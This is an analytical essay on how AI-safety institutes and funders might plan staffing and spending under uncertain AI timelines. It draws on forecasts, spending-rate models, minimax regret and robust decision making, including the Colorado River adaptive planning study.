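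Slow projects can be that much better because some of them compound. In 2009, Ord and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people have joined. Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance when Ord met him about ten years ago, and hundreds of people now work in it. These examples show that large returns are possible, but they are poor evidence of what an average project achieves, because Ord picked successes he knew well and did not include fields and movements that never grew.

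The 80% figure is also based on too simple a deadline, with the book having no value if AI arrives in year four and full value if AI arrives in year six. A book whose readers change careers probably does most of its good some years after publication, so the discount for such projects should be larger than Ord's.

### How well short-term work transfers

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with much of Ord's argument but still thought most people should focus on short timelines. He gave roughly a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five. He also made the argument about leverage and added that people think more practically about problems close at hand. His most useful point for an organisation is that work for short timelines generally keeps its value if AI comes late, while work for long timelines is less useful if AI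 comes early.

Transfer can change the result for the institute's team. Suppose the safety procedures are worth t units in the middle and late worlds instead of nothing. Their score becomes 3p + t(1 − p), while the training still scores 2(1 − p). If the board gives the early world a 30% probability, the procedures score higher when t exceeds 0.71, about a third of the training's value in those later worlds. At 20%, t has to exceed 1.25, or more than 60% of the training's value. At 40% or above, the procedures do at least as well even if they are worthless later. A board that puts the probability near 30% needs a better estimate of transfer more than another forecast.

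Greenblatt offered no measurements of how much short-term work transfers, which probably depends on the job. Forethought agrees that urgent work can build a research community that later turns to other problems. Somebody who has learned to test an AI model for dangerous behaviour can test a different model in 2035. A relationship with a particular official is less durable, since the United States will have held two more presidential elections by then. Ord points out that different companies may lead the industry and that China may have caught up in chips. He advises people who take longer timelines seriously to be less keen on work tailored to the present situation. Short-term work is attractive because current conditions are predictable, but fitting the work closely to those conditions can make it less useful later.

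Greenblatt found one objection more persuasive than the others. His conclusion weakens if a large share of work should go towards improving the future instead of preventing a takeover, and that work has more leverage when AI comes late. He doubted both premises but was very unsure.

### Two plans based on short timelines

Nikola Jurkovic has twice published advice for people with short AI timelines. In *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2024), published in December 2024, he expected AGI by the end of 2027, meaning AI able to do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022. He drew on workshops with about 50 participants. He advised readers to join one of the few organisations that would have influence, make a plan for each year, and "speedrun everything". He said that anyone doing one job to qualify for another should try to get the second job right away. He thought outsiders without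 money, reputation or connections would have little leverage. He considered some long-term bets worth making, but thought they should be given less weight.

The post included dated predictions. Two of the dates have passed, and two more fall at the end of 2026.

| Prediction | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| About 85% on SWE-bench, the test of fixing software bugs | June 2025 | The best score was still below 75% |
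| AI does most two-hour software tasks competently | End of 2025 | About half of five-hour tasks on METR's tests, according to Cotra |
| AI does coding tasks of several days competently | End of 2026 | About half of 12-hour tasks by March 2026, on an imprecise estimate |
| US government control of AI companies, close to nationalisation | Late 2026 | Had not happened by early December |
| AGI | End of 2027 | Still open |

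Jurkovic was too optimistic about the bug-fixing test but close to right about the length of tasks AI could complete, at least on METR's tests. That measure only requires AI to succeed half the time, which isn't quite competence, and the test tasks are tidier than most real work. His largest miss so far was expecting strong political will for nationalisation in 2025 or 2026, which led him to urge people to prepare plans for it.

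Others who expected very fast progress had a similar year. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments that AI might manage eight-hour tasks half the time by August 2025. Instead, the length of task AI could manage was doubling every 135 days, faster than the historical rate of about every 210 days but without a large jump. In February 2026, Jurkovic moved his median for AGI to the end of 2029. He wrote that his predictions had been "a bit too bullish" and that progress had affected the real world less than he expected. In November, after METR's assessment, he moved it back to about the end of 2027.

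Also in November, *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) put the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028, assuming nobody slows AI down. Jurkovic argued that in many of the worlds where the leading company fails to solve alignment, avoiding catastrophe would take a pause or a severe slowdown within six to 12 months. He therefore recommended that people without technical skills press AI companies to slow down voluntarily or lobby California's government to make them do so. He recommended lobbying in Washington only if the next six months brought a major incident, about ten times as severe as an earlier one involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He said outside technical experts should measure how fast AI is progressing and investigate evidence of danger, while some researchers continue to work on alignment and control.

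The two posts forecast AI at nearly the same date but recommended quite different things. The 2024 post recommended getting inside an organisation with influence and treated outsiders as hardly mattering, while the 2026 post assigned much of the best work to outsiders. The advice changed partly because little time remains to be hired and promoted, but the change also means that choosing a date doesn't determine a strategy. The 2024 plan went wrong mostly in its view of governments, which a more accurate forecast of AI's abilities would not have corrected.

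Nobody can yet tell whether following the 2024 advice was a mistake. A three-year project that an institute turned down that December would still be a year from producing results. If transformative AI has arrived by then, the institute will have been right to refuse. The 2026 advice will take less time to judge. If the example institute moved all 20 staff to a campaign for a pause, 12 months would cost its usual $5 million. By the end of 2027 it would know whether a pause had happened, though it might still not know whether one had been necessary.

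### What a bet on one early date can cost

An organisation that plans for a single early date gives up projects that would mature after it. The evidence that this happens is mostly personal, such as Ord's account of a book he thought he had no time to write. He also says that calls for work on very short timelines are much more common than calls for work on long ones, which suggests that people have shifted their effort but doesn't show by how much. Delaney thinks it would be interesting to analyse how the safety community divides its work between timelines.

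Planning around one short forecast could lead to a shortage of trained people. *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* describes newcomers who come to believe in short timelines and immediately drop everything for work that might produce results quickly, often without the skills to contribute much. This is an informal observation from a post that took half an hour to write. If many people did this, the field would have fewer experienced researchers in the 2030s than if some of them had trained first. However, a newcomer who spends five years on a doctorate publishes less safety research now.

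The risk of running out of money is easy to calculate. Suppose the example institute keeps its $5 million a year in grants and spends its whole reserve on extra work in 2027 and 2028, at $2.5 million a year. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by January 2029, the institute has no reserve, and losing even one large grant would force it to lay off staff. Spending the reserve may still be the right choice if transformative AI is likely enough to arrive before then. The risk of exhausting staff is harder to assess. In a 2024 post, Jurkovic warned readers not to ruin their health by working many more hours, and recommended the same sustainable habits for three years as for ten. This is sensible advice from someone who had thought hard about short timelines, but it isn't evidence of how many people have burned out.

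The best-documented drawback is having to keep changing plans. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* gives two examples of opinion shifting quickly. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop", and two months later he had reversed his view. By the time Rob Wiblin published a video about why experts' timelines had grown longer, expert opinion was already shifting back. An institute that reorganised after each change would have paid twice for recruitment and retraining.

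Writers on both sides also disagree about the risk to the field's credibility. Ord expects some people to dismiss the whole field if 2027 passes quietly, because so many heard of the *AI 2027* scenario as a precise prediction. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* says a crash in AI shares could damage effective altruism's reputation by making imminent AGI less believable, but that it is too early to tell. Dean Valentine (2026), in *Cold Takes*, gives AI that outperforms top experts around a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and thinks missing the date wouldn't discredit AI safety researchers. He compares this to an old post that offered a bet to people with short timelines, which he doesn't think discredited its authors.

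This loss of credibility is a prediction, since 2027, the year most at risk, hasn't begun. But the chance is substantial, because even the AI Futures Project's highest estimate leaves a 35% chance that AI better than top experts arrives after 2027. An institute can reduce the damage by telling officials "it could happen in 2027, and we should be ready" instead of naming 2027 as the date. Unlike most ways of hedging, this requires little sacrifice.

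In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a different writer who uses the name Valentine (2025) proposed agreeing in advance that if the situation in 2028 felt much as it did in June 2025, people should seriously reconsider their focus on doom. He compared this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share if its price falls to a set level. But a stop-loss order needs a price, and he admitted that he couldn't define "basically like it does today" precisely. AI has advanced so much since June 2025 that his condition already looks unlikely to be met, even if transformative AI takes another 20 years. An organisation that wanted such a check would have to base it on something it could observe.

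### Specialise or spread?

Not every organisation has to prepare for every date. In *AGI Timelines in Governance*, Siméon Campos, writing as simeon_c (2022), compared strategies for AGI arriving before and after 2030. He favoured working with AI companies and recruiting senior researchers or highly motivated young people if it arrives before, and building a broad community, developing AI safety in China and working with national governments if it arrives after. He also thought that short timelines justified more risk. For example, a funder who wants a certain organisation to exist but has found only good, not ideal, founders should fund them now if AGI is coming soon, but might otherwise wait a couple of years for better ones.

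A commenter called alexrjl objected that nobody should plan from "a timeline", because only a distribution makes sense under so much uncertainty. Alexrjl argued that moving the median by two years would change the probability of AGI arriving by any given date by only a few percentage points. High-risk strategies therefore looked good only to people who were far too confident about the date, and in alexrjl's view the expected harm from these strategies if AGI came later would exceed the gain if it came sooner.

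A two-year shift in the median forecast matters more now than it did in 2022. On a distribution shaped like the invented one in the first section but with a median 22 years away, moving the median two years closer raises the chance of arrival within ten years by about three points. With a median seven years away, the same shift raises the chance of arrival within four years from 29% to 41%, which can matter a good deal to someone who already expects AI soon. The warning about confidence still applies, because even at 41%, a plan that needs AI to arrive within four years is more likely to be wrong than right.

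Campos accepted the objection for the movement as a whole. Despite his own fairly short timelines, he wanted funders to hedge, for example by supporting AI safety in China. But he thought that weighing a whole distribution of timelines was too demanding for individuals and even for organisations. He thought they should aim to solve their part of the problem by a certain year. Such a target year is a way of organising work and can differ from the year the staff consider most likely.

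The argmax post offers a method for choosing such a target ("argmax" is the mathematical term for the option with the highest score). People write down their probabilities for AGI in 2027, 2032 and 2042, then the plan they would follow if they were certain of each date. They estimate how much each plan would reduce the danger, multiply by the probability of its date, and work on the plan with the highest score. Institutes can use the method too, and they may reach different answers even if they have the same forecast. A group of experienced model testers might find that its 2027 plan scores highest, while a group that is good at teaching might get the highest score for its 2042 plan. Delaney likewise thinks that staff at leading AI companies should concentrate on very short timelines and secondary-school pupils on longer ones, even if they share a forecast.

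The method scores each plan only in the world it was made for, so it ignores the transfer that Greenblatt considers important. It can also send too many teams in the same direction if each uses it separately. At a 50% chance of the early world, every team like the institute's would write safety procedures, but the tenth set of procedures adds less than the first. Once another set is worth less than 2 units in the early world, the next team should train researchers instead, again assuming that nothing transfers. A funder who supports many teams can make that adjustment, but a single team usually can't because it doesn't know what the others are doing.

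Jurkovic believes most people doing nontechnical work on AI safety are following plans too slow to pay off within 12 months. Ord believes the community probably underrates work that takes five years or more. Both could be right if much current work takes two or three years to pay off. The field would then be reasonably prepared for AI around 2029 or 2030 but poorly prepared for it in 2027 or 2040, even though each organisation might think it was being prudent.

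Specialising in the short plan is therefore reasonable for the example institute if its staff are unusually good at urgent work and somebody else is doing the slow work. Before committing all 20 staff, the director could check the second condition by asking the institute's largest funders how much of their other spending would still be useful if transformative AI arrived in 2033, and how much would be useful only if it arrived in 2045.

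## Models of how fast to spend

Funders have much the same problem with money as institutes have with staff. They can pay for work now, or invest the money and pay for more work later, if it isn't too late by then. Several researchers have modelled this choice mathematically, treating the arrival of AI as a deadline with an unknown date.

In the simplest model, money is worthless once the deadline has passed. If the deadline has a chance h of arriving each year and investments grow by r a year, a dollar saved for one year has an expected value of (1 − h)(1 + r) dollars. With h at 10% and r at 5%, that is 94.5 cents. The chance of the deadline arriving acts like a discount rate, so saving is worthwhile only if investment growth more than offsets it.

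A median forecast gives a rough value for h. If the median is n years away and the yearly chance never changes, then h = 1 − 0.5^(1/n). The post *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, addressed to a well-known charity evaluator, derives rates of 3.8% and 1.9% from forecasts with medians of 2040 and 2059. (TAI is transformative AI.) Shorter forecasts give much higher rates:

| Median deadline | Yearly chance of arrival | Investment return needed to break even |
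|---|---|---|
| 3 years away | 20.6% | 26.0% |
| 7 years away | 9.4% | 10.4% |
| 18 years away | 3.8% | 3.9% |
| 36 years away | 1.9% | 1.9% |

In every row, the break-even return doubles the money by the median date, which makes up for the 50% chance that the money will come too late.

According to the post, a constant rate is also too simple. On the invented distribution in the first section, with a median seven years away, the chance that AI arrives in a given year, if it hasn't already, rises from 2.6% in 2027 to about 11% in 2031 and falls below 8% by the twentieth year. Holding money back during 2027 therefore carries much less risk of AI arriving before the money is spent than holding it back during 2031.

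### Cook and Corlouer's model

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all the money meant for reducing AI risk, estimated at about $4 billion. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence over how companies and governments develop AI, and the rest grows. The model tracks the stocks of money, research and influence. In the table, a and b are yearly spending on research and influence respectively, in millions of dollars, and the numbers are Cook's best guesses.

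| Stock | Change per year | What the numbers mean |
|---|---|---|
| Money, M | rM − a − b | Growth, r, starts at 20% a year and falls to 8.5% |
| Research, R | a^0.3 − 0.03R | Doubling the spending buys 23% more new research; 3% of existing research goes out of date each year |
| Influence, I | c × b^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I | Doubling the spending buys 15% more new influence; competition, c, makes it dearer over time; half of it fades in under three years |

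The models' results depend heavily on the small exponents. With an exponent of 0.3, a billion dollars spent evenly over ten years buys five times as much research as a billion spent in one year, assuming none of the research goes out of date. This gives funders a reason to start early even if AI is far away, and to avoid spending everything at once even if it is close.

Research and influence combine into a single measure of preparedness, S, in which more of one can partly make up for a lack of the other. The probability that AGI goes well is an S-shaped function of preparedness, Q = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(S − S₀))), where k sets the steepness of the curve and S₀ is the level of preparedness that gives a 50% chance. In the medium-difficulty case, AGI arriving in 2022 would have had a 10% chance of going well.

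The user then enters a timeline as two points, such as a 50% chance of AGI by 2040 and 75% by 2060, and the program fits a lopsided curve to them. The funder's aim is to make U as large as possible, where

U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−0.02t) dt

U is the chance of success at each date, weighted by the probability density p(t) of AGI arriving then and summed over dates. The last factor is a discount of 2% a year for other catastrophes that might make the work useless. The program searches numerically for the best spending schedule but isn't guaranteed to find it.

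Cook and Corlouer ran nine cases. These are the average shares of capital that the funder would spend each year from 2022 to 2030:

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | AGI median 2030 | AGI median 2040 | AGI median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Cook and Corlouer tentatively concluded that funders together should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that funders were actually spending at most 3%.

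The best schedule usually beat a policy of spending only the interest by 5–15%. That policy still spends quickly, because with growth at 20% it means giving away a fifth of the capital in the first year. The gain over spending a flat 4% a year ranged from under 2% in the hard case with a 2050 median to 39% in the medium case with a 2030 median. These are proportional gains in U, so in a run where U was 0.32, a 10% gain would add about three percentage points to the chance of success.

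The nine cases are now mainly of historical interest. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that forecasts have since moved earlier and closer together. The equations depend on how many years remain, and a 2030 median was about eight years away at the time. A funder starting in January 2027 with a median of 2035 is therefore in a similar position to the "short" column. The table doesn't cover a funder who expects AGI around 2029. Practice has changed too. Good Ventures is one of the largest funders of AI safety, and one of its founders writes in an article from Stanford PACS, a philanthropy research centre, that she and her husband are approaching a "spend-down rate". That rate covers all their causes, not only AI safety.

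### How far the inputs change the answer

The model has around 40 inputs, and Cook spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". Some inputs affect U more than the spending schedule does. Halving the starting money cut U by 31%, about twice the gain from using the best schedule instead of spending the interest.

The $4 billion in starting money soon became doubtful. Cook derived it from $32.3 billion in wealth, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed less than three weeks after publication. Without his fortune, the community's capital would have grown by 6% or 7% a year since 2015, compared with the 20% in the model. Cook and Corlouer had tried 5% growth, which made the best spending schedule slower but still faster than funders' actual spending.

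A month later, Cook added a version that drew nearly all the inputs at random from ranges he found plausible. The best fixed spending rate was then only 4–6% a year. If the funder could change the rate once, the best plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. He used few samples, so these figures are rough too, but they are a better guide than the 35% for a funder who doesn't trust any particular set of inputs.

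The results for a "fire alarm", a clear sign that AGI is close, are the least reliable. A six-month warning, during which the funder could spend a tenth of the money, raised U by 36%. Cook assumed that spending after the alarm has a lower exponent, 0.05 for research instead of 0.3, to represent worse returns. But the effect of a lower exponent depends on the units. If the funder counts in millions, half a million dollars is 0.5, and 0.5^0.05 is larger than 0.5^0.3, so returns appear to improve. If the funder counts in single dollars, the same change makes returns about 27 times worse. This problem doesn't affect the nine main cases, which have no alarm.

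### A simpler model with lower rates

In a simpler model by Michael Dickens, the funder decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research. If the median forecast for AGI is 2050, the best spending rate peaks at about 3% of capital a year. If the median is ten years away, the best rate is 5% a year for the first decade and 1–2% after that. If it is 100 years away, the best plan is to spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year.

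Two of Dickens's assumptions help explain why these rates are so low. The first is that any sum of money turns into research instantly, so the funder gains nothing by spreading spending out. The second is that money left over after a successful transition remains valuable, whereas Cook and Corlouer give it no value. Dickens also gave it no value in an earlier draft, and the best plan was then to spend a much larger share of the money each decade, and in some conditions all of it. Two funders with the same forecast could therefore choose very different rates because they disagree about how valuable leftover money will be after AGI.

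### What a confident mistake costs

Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, used the model to estimate how much a funder gains by correcting a wrong forecast. He compared a short timeline (median 2027) with a medium one (median 2039). A funder who went from near certainty in the medium timeline to near certainty in the short one, and revised their spending plan accordingly, would raise U by 40%. The reverse correction would raise it by 20%.

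On those figures, it is worse to be wrongly confident that AI is far away, because the deadline arrives while most of the money is unspent. But across his full set of runs, Cook finds the greatest gains where a funder is highly confident in short timelines and mistaken, especially if the problem is hard. That funder has spent quickly, at poor returns, and has little left when the later deadline approaches. The headline figures assume medium difficulty, which may explain part of the conflict but not all of it. The results support the claim that both mistakes are serious, but they don't settle which is worse.

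Small corrections to the probability of the short timeline hardly matter. Cook found little or no gain from a change of less than ten percentage points, and very little from moving between 40% and 60%. This is to be expected near the top of a smooth curve, where halving the error cuts the loss to about a quarter. A board has better uses for its time than debating whether the probability is 45% or 55%. A jump from 20% to 50%, like the one the example institute might make after November's news, is large enough to justify planning again.

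Cook concluded that people convinced of short timelines have the most to gain from checking their forecast if they are giving up future capacity in order to act now. He also thought funders were spending so little in 2022 that spending somewhat more made sense on either timeline.

### When labour is worth most

An institute can't save a researcher's year for later, but it can use the year for either direct work or training, recruiting and planning that make later work more productive. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) discusses how to choose between them. People see distant problems less clearly, so specific research done decades early may address the wrong danger or become redundant. Choosing a better direction, improving skills and enlarging the field are all worth more the earlier they happen. Some research also has to go through many stages in order,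 which is a reason to start sooner, though Ord was unsure how much sooner.

Ord thought it plausible that specific research done then was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growth might be worth ten times as much. He assumed that human-level AI was 25 to 35 years away. At 20% growth a year, an hour spent on growth becomes about 95 hours after 25 years but only 2.5 after five. Someone who accepts his reasoning and a five-year forecast should therefore do far more direct work than he advised.

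Owen Cotton-Barratt had a reply even for people who thought AI was probably far away. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared preparing for AI within 20 years with preparing for AI in the 50 years after that. He assumed that the chance of solving a problem rises with the logarithm of the work done on it. An extra hour is then worth 1/x, where x is the total work the problem will ever receive. This formula captures the argument that short timelines are neglected. The value of "soon" work relative to "later" work is the product of three ratios, for which he took median estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute:

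- the probability of AI soon relative to later, 0.22
- how well today's work fits the problem in each case, 1.5
- the total work the later problem will receive relative to the soon one, 10

The product is 3.3, so an hour aimed at early AI was worth about three times as much as an hour aimed at late AI, although early AI was less than a quarter as likely. In a second model, work today attracts more work tomorrow, so the total grows exponentially. The result depends on only two ratios, the relative likelihood of early AI (0.22) and a ratio for the work already done on each problem, estimated at 3 in favour of "soon". Their product is 0.66, so in this model work on late AI is about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early AI.

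Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to be somewhere in between. The inputs were a handful of guesses. The five estimates of the third ratio ranged from 1.4 to 30, and using 1.4 instead of 10 reverses the first model's answer. The probabilities have changed more than the other inputs since 2015. On the invented distribution with a seven-year median, AI by early 2035 is about 1.3 times as likely as AI in the following 50 years. With the other estimates unchanged, both models then favour early AI, by about 19 to 1 and 4 to 1. The 19 to 1 figure is surely too high, because the early problem has received far more work than anyone expected in 2015.

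Cook and Corlouer also built a model of labour, in which a team can either build its capacity or "crunch" by using up skills and goodwill on work that helps immediately but soon goes out of date. With a median AGI date of 2030, the best plan used up 5–10% of capacity a year, and with later medians at most 3%. In every case, the heaviest crunch came after the most likely year for AGI. This timing follows from the assumption that capacity grows by 20–40% a year. It is a good reason to doubt that assumption, as is the fact that few institutes can grow that fast for a decade.

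### If investments grow with AI

All these models treat the return on savings as independent of how fast AI advances. But if AI is about to transform the economy, shares in AI companies may rise enormously first. In Forethought's 2026 podcast *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson suggest that a donor who takes this prospect seriously could plausibly expect returns of 10 to 100 times. They also deny that AGI is a hard deadline for spending. AI workers could remove the shortage of people that now makes large sums hard to spend well, so most of the money might do more good during the intelligence explosion than before it. With a tenfold return, waiting does more good in expectation if there is more than a one-in-ten chance that each dollar will still be as useful as a dollar spent now.

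Carol N's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (2026) is a reply to MacAskill on behalf of Manifund, a grant-making platform. According to Carol N, MacAskill suggested in a draft that a large donor might give away 5% of its present budget before the end of 2029. Manifund's figure was 30–50%. Ignoring investment returns, these work out to about 1.5% a year and 10–18% a year.

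Carol N's main argument is that future donors already own AI shares. A donor with $1 billion might supply half of this year's funding. If everyone's shares rise tenfold, the same donor has $10 billion, but others may by then be giving a trillion dollars a year. If influence depends on a donor's share of total funding, waiting has cut the donor's influence from a half to about 1%. Cook and Corlouer had briefly tried adding new funders to their model and doubted that it would change much, but they were not imagining newcomers on this scale. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away shares worth $112 billion at the company's stock market debut price, across all causes.

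New donors may still arrive too late to replace early ones. *We need unhobbled donors* argues that new organisations need years to earn the trust of officials and journalists, and that giving too early does little harm compared with giving too late. MacAskill partly shares this worry, and says his case for waiting might fail if giving well at scale depends on real-world lessons that have to be learned one after another. The dispute is therefore partly about whether AI can shorten lead times, and nobody has good evidence on that yet.

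Other recent work changes different assumptions. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) ties progress in safety research to the share of computing power that research receives, but it is about AI developers rather than donors. The post *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (2026) offers a rule simple enough to use by hand. A donor who knew that n years remained would give 1/n of the money each year, so a donor who doesn't know averages those fractions over the possible dates. Suppose the example institute's three worlds are equally likely and leave two, six and 18 years from January 2027. The donor gives (1/2 + 1/6 + 1/18) ÷ 3, or 24%, in the first year. If the early world hasn't arrived by January 2029, four or 16 years remain, and the donor gives 16% of what is left. Because the share changes over time, the post recommends recalculating it before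 each donation. The rule leaves out investment returns.

### From all funders to one institute

None of these percentages applies directly to the example institute. Its reserve equals one year's spending, so it already spends 100% of its capital each year and replaces the money with grants. Cook and Corlouer studied spending by the whole field, so their 35% is not advice about how quickly an institute should spend its reserve.

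Diminishing returns also affect a small organisation differently. If the funder in the model spends 12% of $4 billion, or $480 million, each year, the institute's budget is about 1% of that. One more dollar from the institute hardly changes what the next dollar buys, so the single funder's main reason to spread spending over many years barely applies to the institute. The institute is limited by how fast it can hire and train people.

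Funders also react to each other. If the largest one plans to spend early, a smaller one may do more good by saving for the years when money is scarce, but if the largest saves, the smaller one should probably spend now. MacAskill and Davidson likewise think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

The institute's reserve is a poor way to fund later spending. At 4% interest, it breaks even only if the yearly chance of the deadline is below 3.8%, and a board that gives the early world a 20% probability is assuming a chance of more than 10% a year for 2027 and 2028. The reason to keep the reserve is that a grant might not be renewed, a risk that none of these models includes.

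The institute can still ask its funders which schedule they are following. If the largest plans to give away half its money by the end of 2029, the four-year project may need other funding for 2030, its final year.

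## Robust decision making: testing plans against many futures

In robust decision making, analysts first look for the futures in which each plan fails, then ask how likely those futures would have to be to change the choice of plan. A spending model, by contrast, can't produce a recommended budget until somebody has assigned a probability to every date.

Lempert, Popper and Bankes set out the method in a book for RAND, *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). They asked what people can do now that will still serve them in the long run, rather than what the future will bring. Computers do the repetitive work of trying out assumptions, while people think up the plans and decide which failures they can accept.

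### Setting up the test

The decision makers first list their goals, the actions open to them, the uncertainties they can't control, and how the actions and uncertainties affect the results. A computer model usually represents these relationships. For the example institute, the actions are its three plans, and the uncertainties include the date of transformative AI, how long a new researcher takes to become useful, and whether grants continue.

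Analysts then test every plan against many futures, each with a different combination of values for the uncertainties. No future counts as the expected one, but all must be plausible. In an early study of climate policy, Robalino and Lempert kept only simulated histories that matched economic data for 1950 to 2000. From these they picked a varied set of 1,611, and projected emissions for the middle of this century still differed by up to a factor of ten. An institute could likewise discard any simulated history of AI that contradicts measurements from the past few years.

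A full simulation would score each plan in every future, but nine invented scores are enough to show how the comparison works. The figure in brackets after each score is its regret, which is the difference between that score and the best score in the same column.

| Plan | Early world | Middle world | Late world | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 (0) | 5 (3) | 2 (10) | 10 |
| Long | 1 (9) | 8 (0) | 12 (0) | 9 |
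| Mixed | 7 (3) | 8 (0) | 9 (3) | 3 |

The long plan matures only in 2037, but it scores 8 in the table's middle world on the assumption that a field six years in the making is already useful. The mixed plan scores the same there because some of its capacity is in place and its urgent work has produced results.

### Finding the failures and amending the plan

The next step is to describe the conditions in which a plan fails. In a large study, software searches thousands of runs for a short description that fits most of the failures and few of the successes, a technique called scenario discovery. The institute can do this by hand. Suppose the board counts any score below 5 as failure, and scores change steadily between the three dates. Then the long plan fails if transformative AI arrives before about spring 2031, the short plan fails if it arrives after the start of 2033, and the mixed plan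 never fails.

This is more useful to a board than calling the long plan "risky". Trustees who like the long plan can ask what would make it work if AI arrived in 2029 or 2030. They might add a team whose work produces results within 18 months, which would make the plan more like the mixed one. Planners call this a hedging action because it improves results under the bad conditions. A shaping action makes the bad conditions less likely, for example if a governance institute helped to bring about a slowdown.

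The analysts then test the amended plan, preferably in new futures chosen to make it fail. For the mixed plan, they might try futures in which a team half the usual size achieves almost nothing, or in which the institute loses a large grant in its second year. They repeat the cycle until the board is willing to accept the remaining failures, or until nobody can find an affordable way to remove them.

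### Minimax regret and satisficing

Minimax regret is a rule for choosing the plan whose largest regret is smallest. In symbols, if u(s, f) is the score of plan s in future f, then

regret(s, f) = (best score of any plan in f) − u(s, f)

and the rule picks the plan with the smallest maximum regret over all futures. The institute's maximum regrets are 10, 9 and 3, so it would choose the mixed plan. The mixed plan is the sole best plan in none of the three worlds.

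Satisficing means setting a minimum standard and preferring the plan that meets it in the most futures. At a standard of 5, the mixed plan passes in all three worlds and each of the other plans passes in two. At a standard of 10, the mixed plan never passes, while the short and long plans pass in one world each. The preferred plan therefore depends heavily on the standard. If the institute's work has no effect until it reaches a critical size, for example because officials will only listen to the leading group in a field, a plan that scores fairly well in every world may still achieve nothing.

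Analysts can also combine the rules by counting the futures in which a plan's regret stays within a limit. Robalino and Lempert used this approach to ask whether subsidies for clean technology add anything to a carbon tax, comparing each policy alone, both together and neither. Using both was robust by this count and had the smallest maximum regret. The rules don't always give the same ranking. If the institute's board accepts regrets of up to 3, the mixed plan passes in every world. If it accepts only 2, the long plan passes in two worlds and the mixed plan in one.

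### How likely would the early world have to be?

Neither rule requires a probability, but the board can bring probabilities in once it has the scores. Let p be the probability of the early world, with the remainder split equally between the middle and late worlds. The expected scores are:

- short plan: 10p + 3.5(1 − p)
- long plan: p + 10(1 − p)
- mixed plan: 7p + 8.5(1 − p)

The short plan beats the mixed plan when the early world is more than 62.5% likely (3p > 5(1 − p), where p is the probability of the early world). The long plan beats the mixed plan only when the early world is less than 20% likely. The 62.5% threshold falls to 50% if all the remaining probability goes to the middle world, and rises to 70% if it all goes to the late world.

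These thresholds show how well a choice stands up to changing forecasts. The board in the earlier example raised its probability of the early world from 20% to 50% after November's news. At 20%, the mixed and long plans tie at 8.2. At 50%, the mixed plan scores 7.75, the short plan 6.75 and the long plan 5.5. If the board had chosen the mixed plan in August, it would have had no reason to abandon it in November, despite the large change in its forecast.

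All of this depends on invented scores, and above all on how much the mixed plan loses in the early world:

| Mixed plan's score in the early world | Probabilities of the early world for which it has the highest expected score |
|---|---|
| 7 | 20% to 62.5% |
| 5 | 27% to 50% |
| 4 | 33% to 45% |
| 3 | None |

At a score of 4, the short plan overtakes the mixed plan at about 45%. At a score of 3, the mixed plan never has the highest expected value with an equal split, but it would still be the minimax regret choice because its largest regret, 7, is lower than those of the other plans.

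The institute should therefore spend its time estimating this loss. Without having to predict when AI will arrive, the director could ask the people doing urgent work what they would drop if half of them moved to long-term projects. If they would drop the least important reports, the mixed plan might keep most of its value. If they could no longer test a new AI model before its release, the loss could be severe.

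### Adaptive pathways on the Colorado River

A mixed plan that never changes wastes effort once the institute learns which future it faces. In an adaptive pathway, planners decide in advance which signs to watch, which values will trigger a change, and what they will do then. RAND's guidance describes near-term investments, signposts to monitor, and other investments to put off. The aim is to avoid irreversible choices that people later regret, such as developing a water supply that turns out to be unnecessary.

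One of the largest applications concerns the Colorado River, which supplies about 40 million people. Between 2010 and 2012, the US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states combined possible river flows, levels of demand and operating rules into 23,508 futures. They simulated the river and its reservoirs month by month to 2060 in each future and checked, among other things, whether enough water flowed from the upper basin to the lower one and whether Lake Mead stayed above 1,000 feet.

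Existing management failed in many of these futures. Scenario discovery traced the lower basin's failures to the combination of a long-term average flow below 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought averaging below 13 million. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep.) Such conditions were already in the historical record, so the planners could not dismiss them as an extreme prediction about climate change.

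The planners then simulated strategies with triggers. Each year, a simulated manager checked the levels of two reservoirs and the previous five years of flow. If these fell below set values, the manager took the next measure from a list that included conservation, wastewater reuse and desalination. In a 2015 follow-up, Bloom compared such strategies with two fixed ones, carrying on as before and taking every measure regardless. The first produced high regret in dry futures and the second in wet ones. The strategies with triggers were more balanced, but they did too little in the driest futures and too much in the wettest. More sensitive triggers met the goals in more futures, at a wider range of costs.

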